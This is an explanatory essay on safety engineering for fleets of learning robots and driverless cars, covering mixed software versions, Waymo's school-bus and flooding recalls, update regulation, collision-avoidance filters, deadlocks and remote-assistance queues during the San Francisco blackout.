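Each policy works perfectly with copies of itself, so the fault would not appear in a simulation of either one alone. If s is the share of vehicles with the new version, mixed encounters make up 2 × s × (1 − s) of the total. This is about 2% when 1% of vehicles have the new version, so the fault should appear fairly soon in the first stage of the release. The share of mixed encounters peaks at 50%, when half the fleet is updated, and falls to zero when the whole fleet is updated.

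Engineers should therefore test old and new versions together, both in simulation and in the closed yard. They should also limit the number of versions in use, because two versions create only one mixed pairing but four create six. A vehicle that returns from a month in the workshop should update before it leaves the depot. Engineers should also keep right-of-way rules separate from the learned policy, so that the company can change them on every vehicle at the same moment.

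Mixed versions did no such harm in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, because the robots there never met.

### How often to update

Evidence about one version does not automatically carry over to the next. If the delivery company tests each weekly version on a tenth of its fleet, it collects 11,200 trips, enough for a bound of about 1 in 3,700 at best. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 19 days. To gather that much evidence before widening each release, the company would have to update the whole fleet less often than weekly or test on a larger share of it.

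Frequent releases also give bad versions more chances to pass by luck. A version that fails on 1% of trips has a 5% chance of completing 300 trips without a failure. If the company tested 52 such versions in a year, it would expect to approve two or three of them. A version that fails on 0.5% of trips would pass 22% of the time.

The company could let the learner train continuously but pick only one version a month to test and release. This may slow learning, and the 96-robot experiment gave weak evidence of such an effect. Releasing a month's changes together may also make the fleet overshoot, as in the two-road model.

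Even a small change to a driving policy needs thorough testing, because it can affect behaviour that seems unrelated, as Waymo found with school buses. A change to the wording of a screen message can reasonably skip most of the tests. Frequent updates are much easier to justify for robots packing phones, since a bad version spoils some packages before an operator notices.

### A release that passed stopped school buses

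On 20 August 2025, Waymo produced a software release with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding up the bus, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. No public information links the fault to fleet learning.

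NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's chronology. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known violation followed on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, after the rate of violations had risen. On 30 October a safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule, and it reached all 3,067 affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

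A small first stage would probably not have caught this fault through citations. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so it received its 12 citations over roughly 17 million miles, or one every 1.4 million miles. At that rate, one per cent of the fleet would have taken about 70 weeks to receive one. Reviewing the cars' recordings would have been faster, since the first known violation led to no citation. Replaying old encounters with school buses might have revealed the fault before the release, because the new version would have tried to move off too early.

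Waymo decided on 2 December to declare a recall, two weeks after the last car had received the fix. Under US law, a recall is a formal response to a safety defect, and a company that owns its cars and updates them remotely doesn't have to bring any of them in.

Violations continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district in Texas had counted 19, and that the district's lawyer wrote that five came after Waymo described its updates in a letter of 5 November. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix, but that delay can't explain another incident on 1 December, which CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* describes.

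A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. The car then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. A test of the software alone would have missed this failure, so tests of a release should include the people who answer the robots' queries.

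In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026). The lack of citations is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the fix worked, because schools close for the summer and many violations never lead to a citation.

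### Withdrawing a version

A company that finds a dangerous fault can restore the previous version, release a correction or restrict where and when the robots work. Restoring the old version is often quickest, if the company has kept it and it still works with the current maps and hardware. Vehicles that are out of contact will keep the faulty version until they reconnect, so different versions will again share the streets. The company should rehearse withdrawing an update on a few vehicles before it needs to.

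Restoring the version from before 20 August would probably have stopped the school bus fault, but it would also have removed any improvements made since then. Restoring an older version doesn't help if it has the same flaw. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a 40 mph road and drove into it at reduced speed. The recall covered software going back to March 2022, so there was probably no recent version without the problem. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles away from fast roads that might flood. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy in May.

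Waymo could also have applied a restriction of this kind around schools. Austin's school district asked the company to stop driving at the times when children get on and off buses. On 24 November, Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo for NHTSA to ask whether it had done so (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to CBT News, the district said that Waymo refused, and the company did not explain why. The restriction would have inconvenienced some passengers but reduced the danger while Waymo established whether the fix worked.

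Lifting a restriction requires evidence too. After the Phoenix failures in April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. A month later, the seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The first set of changes may have been too specific to the closures in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, began sending out new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

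### What needs fresh approval

Some companies publish a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Waymo researchers led by Francesca Favarò, proposes criteria for approving individual releases and treats each release as a new judgement about the remaining risk. Whether a release also needs approval from outside the company depends on where the robots work.

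US federal law does not generally require companies to get approval for new driving software before releasing it. NHTSA relies on investigations, recalls and companies' crash reports. Its follow-up on those reports contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The agency began work on performance requirements for automated driving only in March 2026.

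Vehicles that don't meet existing safety standards, for example because they lack manual controls, need an exemption. Under a procedure NHTSA announced in 2025, the exemption can come with an authorization that limits how the vehicles operate. A company that wants to go beyond those limits has to ask for a change, and NHTSA can also change the limits if a safety problem appears.

In California, a driverless car company must get approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles before it makes certain changes, such as expanding into a new area. If a change would materially affect how a robotaxi company protects passengers, the company must also submit a revised passenger safety plan to the Public Utilities Commission. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, Huneycutt (2026) approved Waymo's revised plan on the commission's behalf in August 2026, nearly nine months after the department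 had approved Waymo's expansion into a larger area and its use of a new type of vehicle.

Citing the San Francisco blackout, San Diego's transit agency had objected that stopped Waymo cars could block its buses and trolleys. The commission's staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review, although they had asked Waymo for more information about protecting riders during disruptions. The approval process therefore considered what happens to passengers in a mass stoppage but left the cars' safety on the road to the other department.

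Many other countries use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before sale. Zastrow (2021) explains that UN Regulation 156 aims to keep software compliant with that approval after updates. The regulation's text, as published by the legal research site Lexploria, requires a manufacturer to consider whether an update changes entries in the approved documents or invalidates the vehicle's earlier test results. Every retrained policy raises this question, because training can change behaviour well beyond the problem that engineers meant to fix. The regulation also requires a way to restore the previous version or reach a safe state if an installation fails. That protects against an interrupted download, but the company needs its own procedure for withdrawing a version that installs correctly and drives badly.

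According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, these rules began to apply in the EU on 7 July 2026 to all new complete vehicles whose makers use updates to change approved characteristics after registration. A separate EU regulation on EUR-Lex requires makers of fully automated vehicles to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. Regulators are also considering mixed software versions, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a plan to let manufacturers get separate approvals for the software in new vehicles and in those already registered.

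A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. They rely more on safety cases, company safety management and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This suits software that keeps changing, but a regulator then has to judge an argument the company wrote. The United Nations (2026) announced that the version for countries with type approval will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of 30 July. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* still lists system updates as a topic for the working group's future work.

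China has the strictest rule on paper. In 2021 its industry ministry told carmakers not to add or update automated driving functions online without approval. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in January 2026 China's representative described a national regulation that builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed requirements. Robotaxi companies there also need local permits, so the ministry's approval of a new version doesn't by itself allow a fleet to operate in a new city.

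## Limiting what robots can do to one another

Every new version of a learned policy needs new tests, but some limits on what the robots do can stay the same across versions. A safety filter between the policy and the motors enforces such a limit by changing or blocking any action that would break it. Engineers then have to prove that the filter, which is fairly simple, enforces the limit, but they don't have to prove anything about the neural network.

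### A speed limit that depends on the gap

The usual way to keep two robots apart is a control barrier function, a quantity h that measures how much room they have left. It is positive while they are far enough apart and zero at the limit. As *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) sets out, the filter keeps h from falling below zero by allowing only movements for which

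dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α sets how quickly the robots may use up their room. The rate at which h may fall shrinks as h does, reaching zero when h is zero.

Suppose two robots are 2 m apart and must stay at least 1 m apart. If d is the distance between them, engineers can use h = d² − 1, which is 3 at this distance. If the gap closes at speed v, then h changes at a rate of −2 × d × v. With α = 1, the condition becomes

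−2 × 2 × v ≥ −3

so the gap may close at no more than 0.75 m/s. If the robots share this equally, each may approach the other at 0.375 m/s. The limit tightens as they get closer:

| Gap | h | Fastest closing speed | Each robot's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 8 | 1.33 m/s | 0.67 m/s |
| 2 m | 3 | 0.75 m/s | 0.375 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.25 | 0.42 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.21 | 0.10 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
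| 1 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two robots that start 2 m apart and always approach each other as fast as allowed are 1.07 m apart after three seconds and never quite reach 1 m. A larger α lets them approach faster and brake later. With α = 4, they could approach each other at 3 m/s when they are 2 m apart.

The shares don't have to be equal. *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated drone swarm in which the drone nearer the goal gets up to three-quarters of the allowance and the one behind yields. At 2 m, the most unequal split would be 0.56 and 0.19 m/s.

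### Changing the action as little as possible

The filter picks the allowed action closest to the one the policy chose. Suppose the policy chooses to move a robot at 0.6 m/s towards its neighbour and 0.2 m/s sideways. The filter cuts the speed towards the neighbour to 0.375 m/s and leaves the sideways speed alone. If the policy had chosen 0.3 m/s towards the neighbour, the filter would have changed nothing. Each further neighbour adds another limit, and the robot solves a small optimisation problem many times a second to find the closest action that satisfies all the limits.

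In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016) developed such filters for robots with different acceleration limits and tested one on four robots. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory where anyone can program the robots over the internet, and a filter corrects visitors' commands before the robots carry them out. In one demonstration, ten robots swapped places with the filter on. The same approach suits a learned policy because the filter needs only the commands, regardless of how the policy produced them.

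### What the guarantee assumes

The condition applies only to the next moment, so it can allow a speed from which the robots can't stop in time. With α = 4, two robots 2 m apart may each approach at 1.5 m/s. If each can brake at no more than 1 m/s², it needs 1.5²/2, or about 1.13 m, to stop. Together they need 2.25 m, so they collide.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) dealt with this by looking further ahead. Before accepting an action, its filter predicts what would happen if every car then braked to a stop along its route. The smallest margin in that prediction replaces h. If the margin stays positive, the cars can still escape by braking at the next step.

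Six filters were tested in simulation on ten deliberately bad driving policies, with 16 cars at a roundabout or 12 at an intersection. Without a filter, the cars collided 1.39 times per kilometre. The five filters that looked one step ahead reduced this to between 0.25 and 1.22, and each of their collisions followed a moment when no available action satisfied all the limits. The sixth filter, which looked ahead to a standstill, had no collisions in 60 one-minute runs.

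A filter corrects a policy's bad actions but doesn't improve the policy, which can keep producing them. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the policies further with the filter on, penalising every correction. When they then tested the policies with the filter off, there were 0.04 collisions per kilometre, down from 0.89. A company that retrains on filtered driving without such a penalty could end up with a policy that depends on its filter.

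Xu and colleagues also replaced 1,264 recorded human drivers at the roundabout with simulated cars running the filtered policies. The simulated cars had no collisions and cut the median travel time from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, but they changed speed far more abruptly than the human drivers. Every car had the filter, and the recordings contained no pedestrians.

If one of two robots 2 m apart ignores its limit and approaches at 1 m/s, the other has to back away at 0.25 m/s to keep the closing speed at 0.75 m/s, and it may not have room. *Can I join you?* (2026) describes humanoid robots that make space for another robot that a person controls remotely. The filter can't change what the remotely controlled robot does, so the paper calls it a safety intervention, not a guarantee of avoiding collisions. Delivery vehicles likewise can't control the human drivers around them.

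A filter can account for unfamiliar robots by treating their movements as uncertain. In an indoor test reported in *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026), two swarms flew through each other without exchanging messages, and no robots collided. Such a filter has to keep larger gaps when it has less information about the other robots.

*Sensing.* A filter can only use the gap that the robot measures. If both robots overestimate the gap by 10 cm, they stop 0.9 m apart instead of 1 m.

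### How delay uses up the margin

Old measurements cause larger errors, because the gap shrinks while the information travels. Two robots that close a 2 m gap at 0.75 m/s and act on positions 0.4 seconds old are really 1.7 m apart, where the limit is 0.56 m/s. Near the 1 m limit, the permitted closing speed is roughly α times the remaining room. If the robots always use their full allowance, they stay 1 m apart only if

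α × delay ≤ 1/e ≈ 0.37

The robots can tolerate a delay of 0.37 seconds with α = 1, but only 0.09 seconds with α = 4, so raising α to get traffic moving faster also requires a network with less delay.

Mikołajczyk and colleagues simulated a swarm in which communication delay grows with the number of drones. The drones take turns on one radio channel, and each turn lasts 5 milliseconds, so each drone transmits every 125 milliseconds in a swarm of 25 and every 500 milliseconds in a swarm of 100. The filter tries to keep drones 0.70 m apart, and a collision means coming within 0.30 m. If the gap between two drones shrinks at 4 m/s, they cross the 0.40 m between those limits in 100 milliseconds.

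Varying the length of the turns made it possible to test the same delay on swarms of different sizes. With updates every 125 milliseconds, no drones collided. At 250 milliseconds, 7% collided in a swarm of 25, 48% in a swarm of 50 and 95% in a swarm of 100. These figures are optimistic for real drones, because the simulation drew a new measurement error at every control step. When an error lasted until the next message, as it would with a real receiver, a few drones in the swarm of 100 collided even with updates every 75 milliseconds.

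Widening the safety margin by raising the target distance from 0.70 to 0.90 m increased the share of drones that collided in the swarm of 50 from 48% to 72%. The drones had to pass through a gate 2.3 m wide, which didn't have room for the wider spacing, so the filter had to relax its limits more often. When each drone estimated a neighbour's current position by fitting a straight line through that neighbour's last four messages, the share that collided fell to 3%.

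### When the limits conflict

Three drones may be unsafe together even though each pair is safe alone, because one drone can avoid its first neighbour by turning left and its second by turning right, but cannot avoid both at once. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* that researchers call such a position a "leaky corner", and that no one knows how to find all of them without redoing the safety analysis for the whole group.

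One approach trains the policy to avoid close encounters among three or more robots. If such an encounter happens anyway, a filter deals with the most urgent pair first. In tests on small Crazyflie drones and in simulations of dense air-taxi traffic, this reduced conflicts without making trips much longer.

It also helps to give robots with more freedom to act more of the responsibility for satisfying the limits. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) tested this in simulations. Before the change, about half of all control steps left at least some robots without an action that satisfied every limit. Afterward, this fell to 6.2%, and the runs with a safety violation fell from 118 of 160 to 24, which is still far too many for vehicles on a street.

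### Shields, simple controllers and learned barriers

Barrier functions suit limits that engineers can express as a distance or a speed. Other methods suit other kinds of limit.

| Method | What happens to the learned action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | The filter moves it to the nearest allowed action | There may be no allowed action |
| Shield | The shield blocks it if it could lead to a broken rule | The number of situations grows very fast |
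| Takeover | A simple controller replaces the policy for a while | The takeover often comes earlier than necessary |
| Learned barrier | A neural network judges how safe it is | Nobody has proved the network right |

A shield enforces a rule written in formal logic, such as "never enter the loading bay while another vehicle is in it". Software uses a model of the robot's surroundings to find, for every situation, the actions that leave the robot able to keep the rule. While the robot works, the shield restricts the policy to those actions. Shields work well for choices such as whether to enter a junction.

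A shield's guarantee depends on how accurate its model is. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that designers usually assume they know how the surroundings will respond, but they seldom know this. Its method uses samples to estimate a range for the probability of each response, then shields the robot against the worst case within those ranges. More samples narrow the ranges, so the shield can allow more actions.

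Large groups are harder to check because ten robots that can each be in 100 places have 10²⁰ possible arrangements. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions one way around this, which is to check each robot separately, assuming the others keep to their own rules. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports no collisions in tests of such local shields. As with barrier filters, one robot that breaks its rules can invalidate the guarantee for its neighbours.

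The third method is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In a delivery vehicle, the first controller would be the learned policy, and the second might only brake in a straight line. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can return control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable again.

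The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still rescue the vehicle. At 5 m/s, a vehicle that takes 0.4 seconds to react and brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 7 m to stop. If engineers can guarantee only half that braking, because the street might be wet, the monitor has to take over while the vehicle is still 12 m from an obstacle, even when the street is dry. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, try to reduce such early takeovers by working out the safe region for the current conditions and choosing among several simple controllers. They also note that filters can make a robot's commands jump back and forth.

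A separate controller that works on a different principle is also less likely to fail in the same situation as the learned component, whereas a copy of that component can share its design faults (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). But every vehicle would still carry the same monitor, so an error in the monitor could stop the whole fleet.

Learned barriers scale to the most robots, but their safety is the least certain. Xu and colleagues mention some that handle more than a thousand robots, but nobody has verified that the networks are right in every situation. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (2025) builds the safety limits into the policy's training, so the robots don't need a separate filter. Crazyflie drones running this policy, which needs only 1.5 MB of memory per drone, started on a circle with a radius of 1 m and crossed to the opposite side without a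 collision. That is encouraging, but a few successful crossings aren't enough to estimate how often the policy fails.

### Eight drones on a collision course

The strongest hardware evidence is for one of the simplest methods. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight drones outdoors and ordered them all to the same point in the air. About twice a second, each drone calculated a box containing everywhere it could be in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. A drone braked and hovered if another drone's box overlapped its own.

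The drones detected all 140 forced conflicts, on average 3.2 seconds before the collision would have happened, and none collided. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below about 1 in 47 if the conflicts were independent. They weren't fully independent, because drones in the same flight shared the weather and radio channel, so the true bound is looser.

The result is more impressive because the radios were poor. Only about 60% of the expected messages arrived, and some took more than two seconds. Phillips and colleagues calculated a 99% probability (1 − 0.4⁵) that at least one of five consecutive messages would arrive. This assumes that losses are independent, but interference that blocked the channel for a few seconds would stop all five.

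*Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) describes another test, with eight e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in a 3 m by 1 m arena. A protective layer took over whenever a robot's infrared sensors detected something too close. This layer needs no messages from other robots, so a network failure can't disable it. It acts late, though, which is acceptable for slow robots but not for cars.

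The delivery company could combine several of these methods. A shield could control entry to junctions and loading bays, a barrier filter could control the gaps between vehicles, and a simple braking controller could take over if either finds no safe action.

### When every robot is safe and none can move

After each outdoor test, the drones hovered until the ground station sent an all-clear. They were safe but could not resolve the conflict themselves.

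A deadlock occurs when every robot obeys its limits and none can move. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a warehouse aisle too narrow for them to pass, and each robot's policy keeps choosing "forward". As the gap shrinks to 1 m, the permitted speed falls to zero. Each filter, working as designed, then replaces "forward" with the closest allowed action, "stop", and the robots stay there until something changes.

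Deadlocks can also happen in open space if the robots' positions are symmetrical. In one of Mikołajczyk and colleagues' simulations, 50 drones had to fly around a pillar. When they knew one another's exact positions, 36% never reached the goal, compared with 8% when the measurements were noisy. The researchers suggest that the noise broke standoffs in which neither drone had a reason to go first.

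Robots first have to recognise a deadlock. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) treats a robot as deadlocked if it hasn't reached its goal but its commanded speed has been zero for longer than a set time. To prevent deadlocks, its method slightly changes the robots' speeds before they meet, without a central computer. The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover robots with identical velocities, so an engineer would still need a way to break exact ties. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) adds an indicator that starts such manoeuvres only when a deadlock threatens, so they don't disturb ordinary work.

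The simplest way to settle which robot goes first is to give some robots priority over others. When two robots meet in the aisle, for example, the one with the lower number could always back up. But a low-priority robot might wait for hours on a busy day, and if a high-priority robot breaks down in the aisle, the others may keep yielding to it.

*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) replaces the fixed order with preferences. For each pair of robots, a table holds two numbers that make one robot slow down more readily than the other. A central controller balances these preferences against the goal of keeping each robot moving and calculates all the robots' accelerations together. The paper proves that, with suitable numbers, the robots never deadlock. In simulation, the other robots adapted when one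 failed. The proof covers identical robots that cross one shared area along straight corridors.

Reservations work for junctions. A vehicle books the junction for a few seconds and waits outside if another vehicle has it. If crossing takes five seconds and each booking adds three in case the vehicle is late, the junction can handle 450 vehicles an hour. Without the extra three seconds it could handle 720, but one late vehicle would disrupt all the bookings after it. Reservations don't bind human drivers or other companies' vehicles unless they use the same system.

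A central planner can resolve cases that local rules can't, such as four vehicles in a ring that are each waiting for the one ahead. But it needs current information from every vehicle, and its failure would affect them all. It also takes longer to compute. The centralised version of Xu and colleagues' filter took 81 milliseconds per step, compared with 13 when each car did its own calculation, and it was no safer. In the delivery fleet, local rules could handle most encounters, and a planner for each district could step in when vehicles have been stuck for, say, 20 seconds.

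### What no pairwise limit prevents

Standing still always satisfies a limit on a pair of robots. If neither moves, the rate of change of h is zero, which is never below −αh as long as h is at or above zero. All 800 delivery vehicles could therefore stop across the city's main roads, each a safe distance from the next, with every filter working correctly.

Vehicles can also keep safe gaps, as the limits on pairs require, and still fill a side street until none can leave, or pass a stop-and-go wave back along a highway. Adding more pairwise limits can't solve these problems. None of them refers to how many robots are in one place or how many act at once, so the company needs separate limits on the group.

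### Caps on density

In *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots*, Shrestha, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) measured how crowding affects a safety filter by simulating 6 cm robots in an arena 80 cm square. The robots had to follow a moving light while staying 7 cm apart, and each could break its limits slightly when it had no other choice.

| Robots | Share of the arena their safety zones cover | Contacts in one run |
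|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15% | 1 |
| 50 | 30% | about 420 |
| 100 | 60% | about 37,000 |
| 137 (no room for more) | 82% | about 86,000 |

Doubling the number of robots from 50 to 100 multiplied the contacts by 87. A test with 25 robots would have suggested that the filter hardly ever fails. Choosing a better filter helped much less at high density. With 100 robots, the best of six designs still had about a third as many contacts as the worst.

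Average density is a poor predictor of how many contacts robots have, though. When the 100 robots circled the light instead of heading towards it, they had only about 350 contacts, a hundredth as many. The arena and the filter were the same, but the robots weren't all trying to reach one spot. A cap should therefore apply to small areas where robots gather, such as a street or a loading bay, as well as to a whole city.

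The side street in the detour example has room for 12 vehicles. The delivery company could issue ten permits for it, leaving some space to manoeuvre. A vehicle needs a permit to enter and returns it when it leaves. Ten vehicles would take the detour, and the rest would wait on the main road or go another way.

The number of permits in use may not match the number of vehicles in the street. A vehicle that breaks down there rightly keeps its permit, but one that loses its network connection after leaving the street may keep its permit too. A vehicle that requests a permit and gets no answer should assume that the street is full. The company also can't count other companies' vehicles, so ten permits may be too many on a day when a competitor uses the same detour.

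### Limits on sudden change

A group can also perform poorly because too many of its members change their behaviour at once. In the two-road model with a = 12, this overshooting made delays 27% higher than necessary.

Suppose the company lets the share of vehicles on the first road change by no more than five percentage points per update. If the share starts at 60%, it goes to 65%, then to the ideal 70%, and stays there. If it starts at 62%, it goes to 67%, then 72%, and then alternates between the two. It still overshoots, but the swings are so small that delays are only 0.3% above the minimum.

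The limit slows the fleet's response. If roadworks close the first road, a fleet that moves five points per week would need 14 weeks to leave it. The company therefore needs an exception for closed roads and other emergencies, and must make sure that a false report can't trigger it for the whole fleet. The limit should never apply to braking.

### Random delays

Britain uses random delays to keep electric-car chargers from acting together. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require a charger to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its rate. The charger generates a new delay, to the nearest second, each time. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and let the maximum be adjusted over a network. According to government guidance titled *Regulations*, the rules cover chargers for homes and workplaces sold in Great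 Britain since 30 June 2022.

The same regulations make the delay more important by requiring chargers to come with default charging hours outside the peak periods, one of which ends at 10 p.m. on weekdays. Without the delay, many chargers could start at exactly 10 p.m. According to *United Kingdom*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, the random delay is meant to prevent chargers from switching on or off simultaneously, which could make the grid unstable. The German solar inverters that would all have disconnected at 50.2 hertz posed a similar danger.

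If the owners of 100,000 cars all set their 7-kilowatt chargers to start at 10 p.m., demand would jump by 700 megawatts within a second or so. With random delays of up to ten minutes, about 167 chargers would start each second, and demand would rise by 70 megawatts a minute. Delays of up to half an hour would slow the rise to 23 megawatts a minute. Power stations have time to respond to either rate.

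If the cars charge for several hours, total demand still reaches 700 megawatts. The delay removes the sudden jump, but it lowers the peak only when each job is short compared with the delay. If every car needed five minutes of charging and delays ranged up to ten minutes, at most about half the cars would be charging at once, and the peak would be about 350 megawatts.

The regulations let an owner cancel the delay. A charger also skips it if another system has already applied an equivalent delay, or if the charger is helping to balance the grid, which requires a quick response.

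The delivery company could use the same method after an outage. Suppose 200 vehicles at one depot are ready to leave, and the gate lets out 12 a minute. If they all set off together, they fill the yard and the last one leaves after almost 17 minutes. With random delays of up to ten minutes, about 20 vehicles a minute reach the gate, and the queue still grows to about 80. With delays of up to 20 minutes, about ten a minute arrive and queues stay short. The maximum delay has to be at least as long as the bottleneck takes to clear the whole group. The method suits only actions that can wait, so a vehicle blocking an ambulance should still move at once.

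## Watching the whole fleet and staffing human help

Caps and random delays protect a fleet only against problems its engineers foresaw. For other problems, a company needs some people to watch the fleet as a whole and others to answer robots' requests remotely. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis sent more requests than its staff could answer promptly, and some of the waiting cars blocked junctions.

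### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But sometimes a car asked remote assistance to confirm that it could go, and waited in place for an answer.

Waymo (2026) described the evening in a filing of 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Some lights were out from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started recalling cars because some of its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and answers took longer. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.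 and hurried to park its cars or return them to their depots.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the others. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more. Some of the retrieved cars had already parked out of the way of traffic.

The same SFCTA account makes a common mistake when it reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The figure of 1,593 counts stops, so a car that stopped at three dark lights counts three times. With 829 cars in the area, the average was 1.9 stops per car. Waymo's filing does not give how many different cars stopped.

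Waymo also objects that not every stop was related to a dark light. Some cars were in heavy traffic or behind another stationary vehicle, and the company says only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car really needed help. The objection is fair, and 1,593 probably overstates the number of stops the dark lights caused. The filing omits the number of stops on an ordinary Saturday, which would have helped readers roughly estimate the excess.

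The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), was written with the fire, police and emergency departments. It lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third was in the way at the substation fire. In seven incidents, Waymo cars blocked the city's buses or trams, one of them for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The agency thinks its records miss many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down.

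Slow answers from remote assistance don't explain all of this. The car at the substation was already in the way at about 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before requests surged. Suspending the service didn't end the trouble quickly, since the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

The cars crossed most dark junctions without a long wait. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first account of the blackout, reports more than 7,000 successful crossings that day. Even if every stop that ended with a car driving on had happened at a different crossing, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no such stop. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended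 its service as soon as the cars started having trouble. But the software decides when a car asks for help, and Waymo acknowledges that it introduced these confirmations in its early days and had to adapt them to its present size.

### How a queue of robots forms

Suppose 600 robotaxis share 60 helpers, and a helper takes 30 seconds to answer each request. Together the helpers can answer 120 requests a minute. A car stands still from when it sends a request until it receives the answer, then drives for a while before it needs help again.

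| Driving time between requests | Answers a minute | Cars waiting for a helper | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 57 | almost none | almost none |
| 4 minutes | 120 | about 60 | 30 seconds |
| 2 minutes | 120 | about 300 | 2.5 minutes |

The helpers need five minutes to answer all 600 cars once. If a car drives for two minutes and spends half a minute with a helper, it must spend the other two and a half minutes waiting. Since 120 cars join the queue each minute and each stays for 2.5 minutes, the queue holds 300. In general,

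cars waiting = n − (c / s) × (d + s)

where n is the number of cars, c the number of helpers, s the minutes per answer and d the minutes of driving between requests. If the result is negative, almost no car waits.

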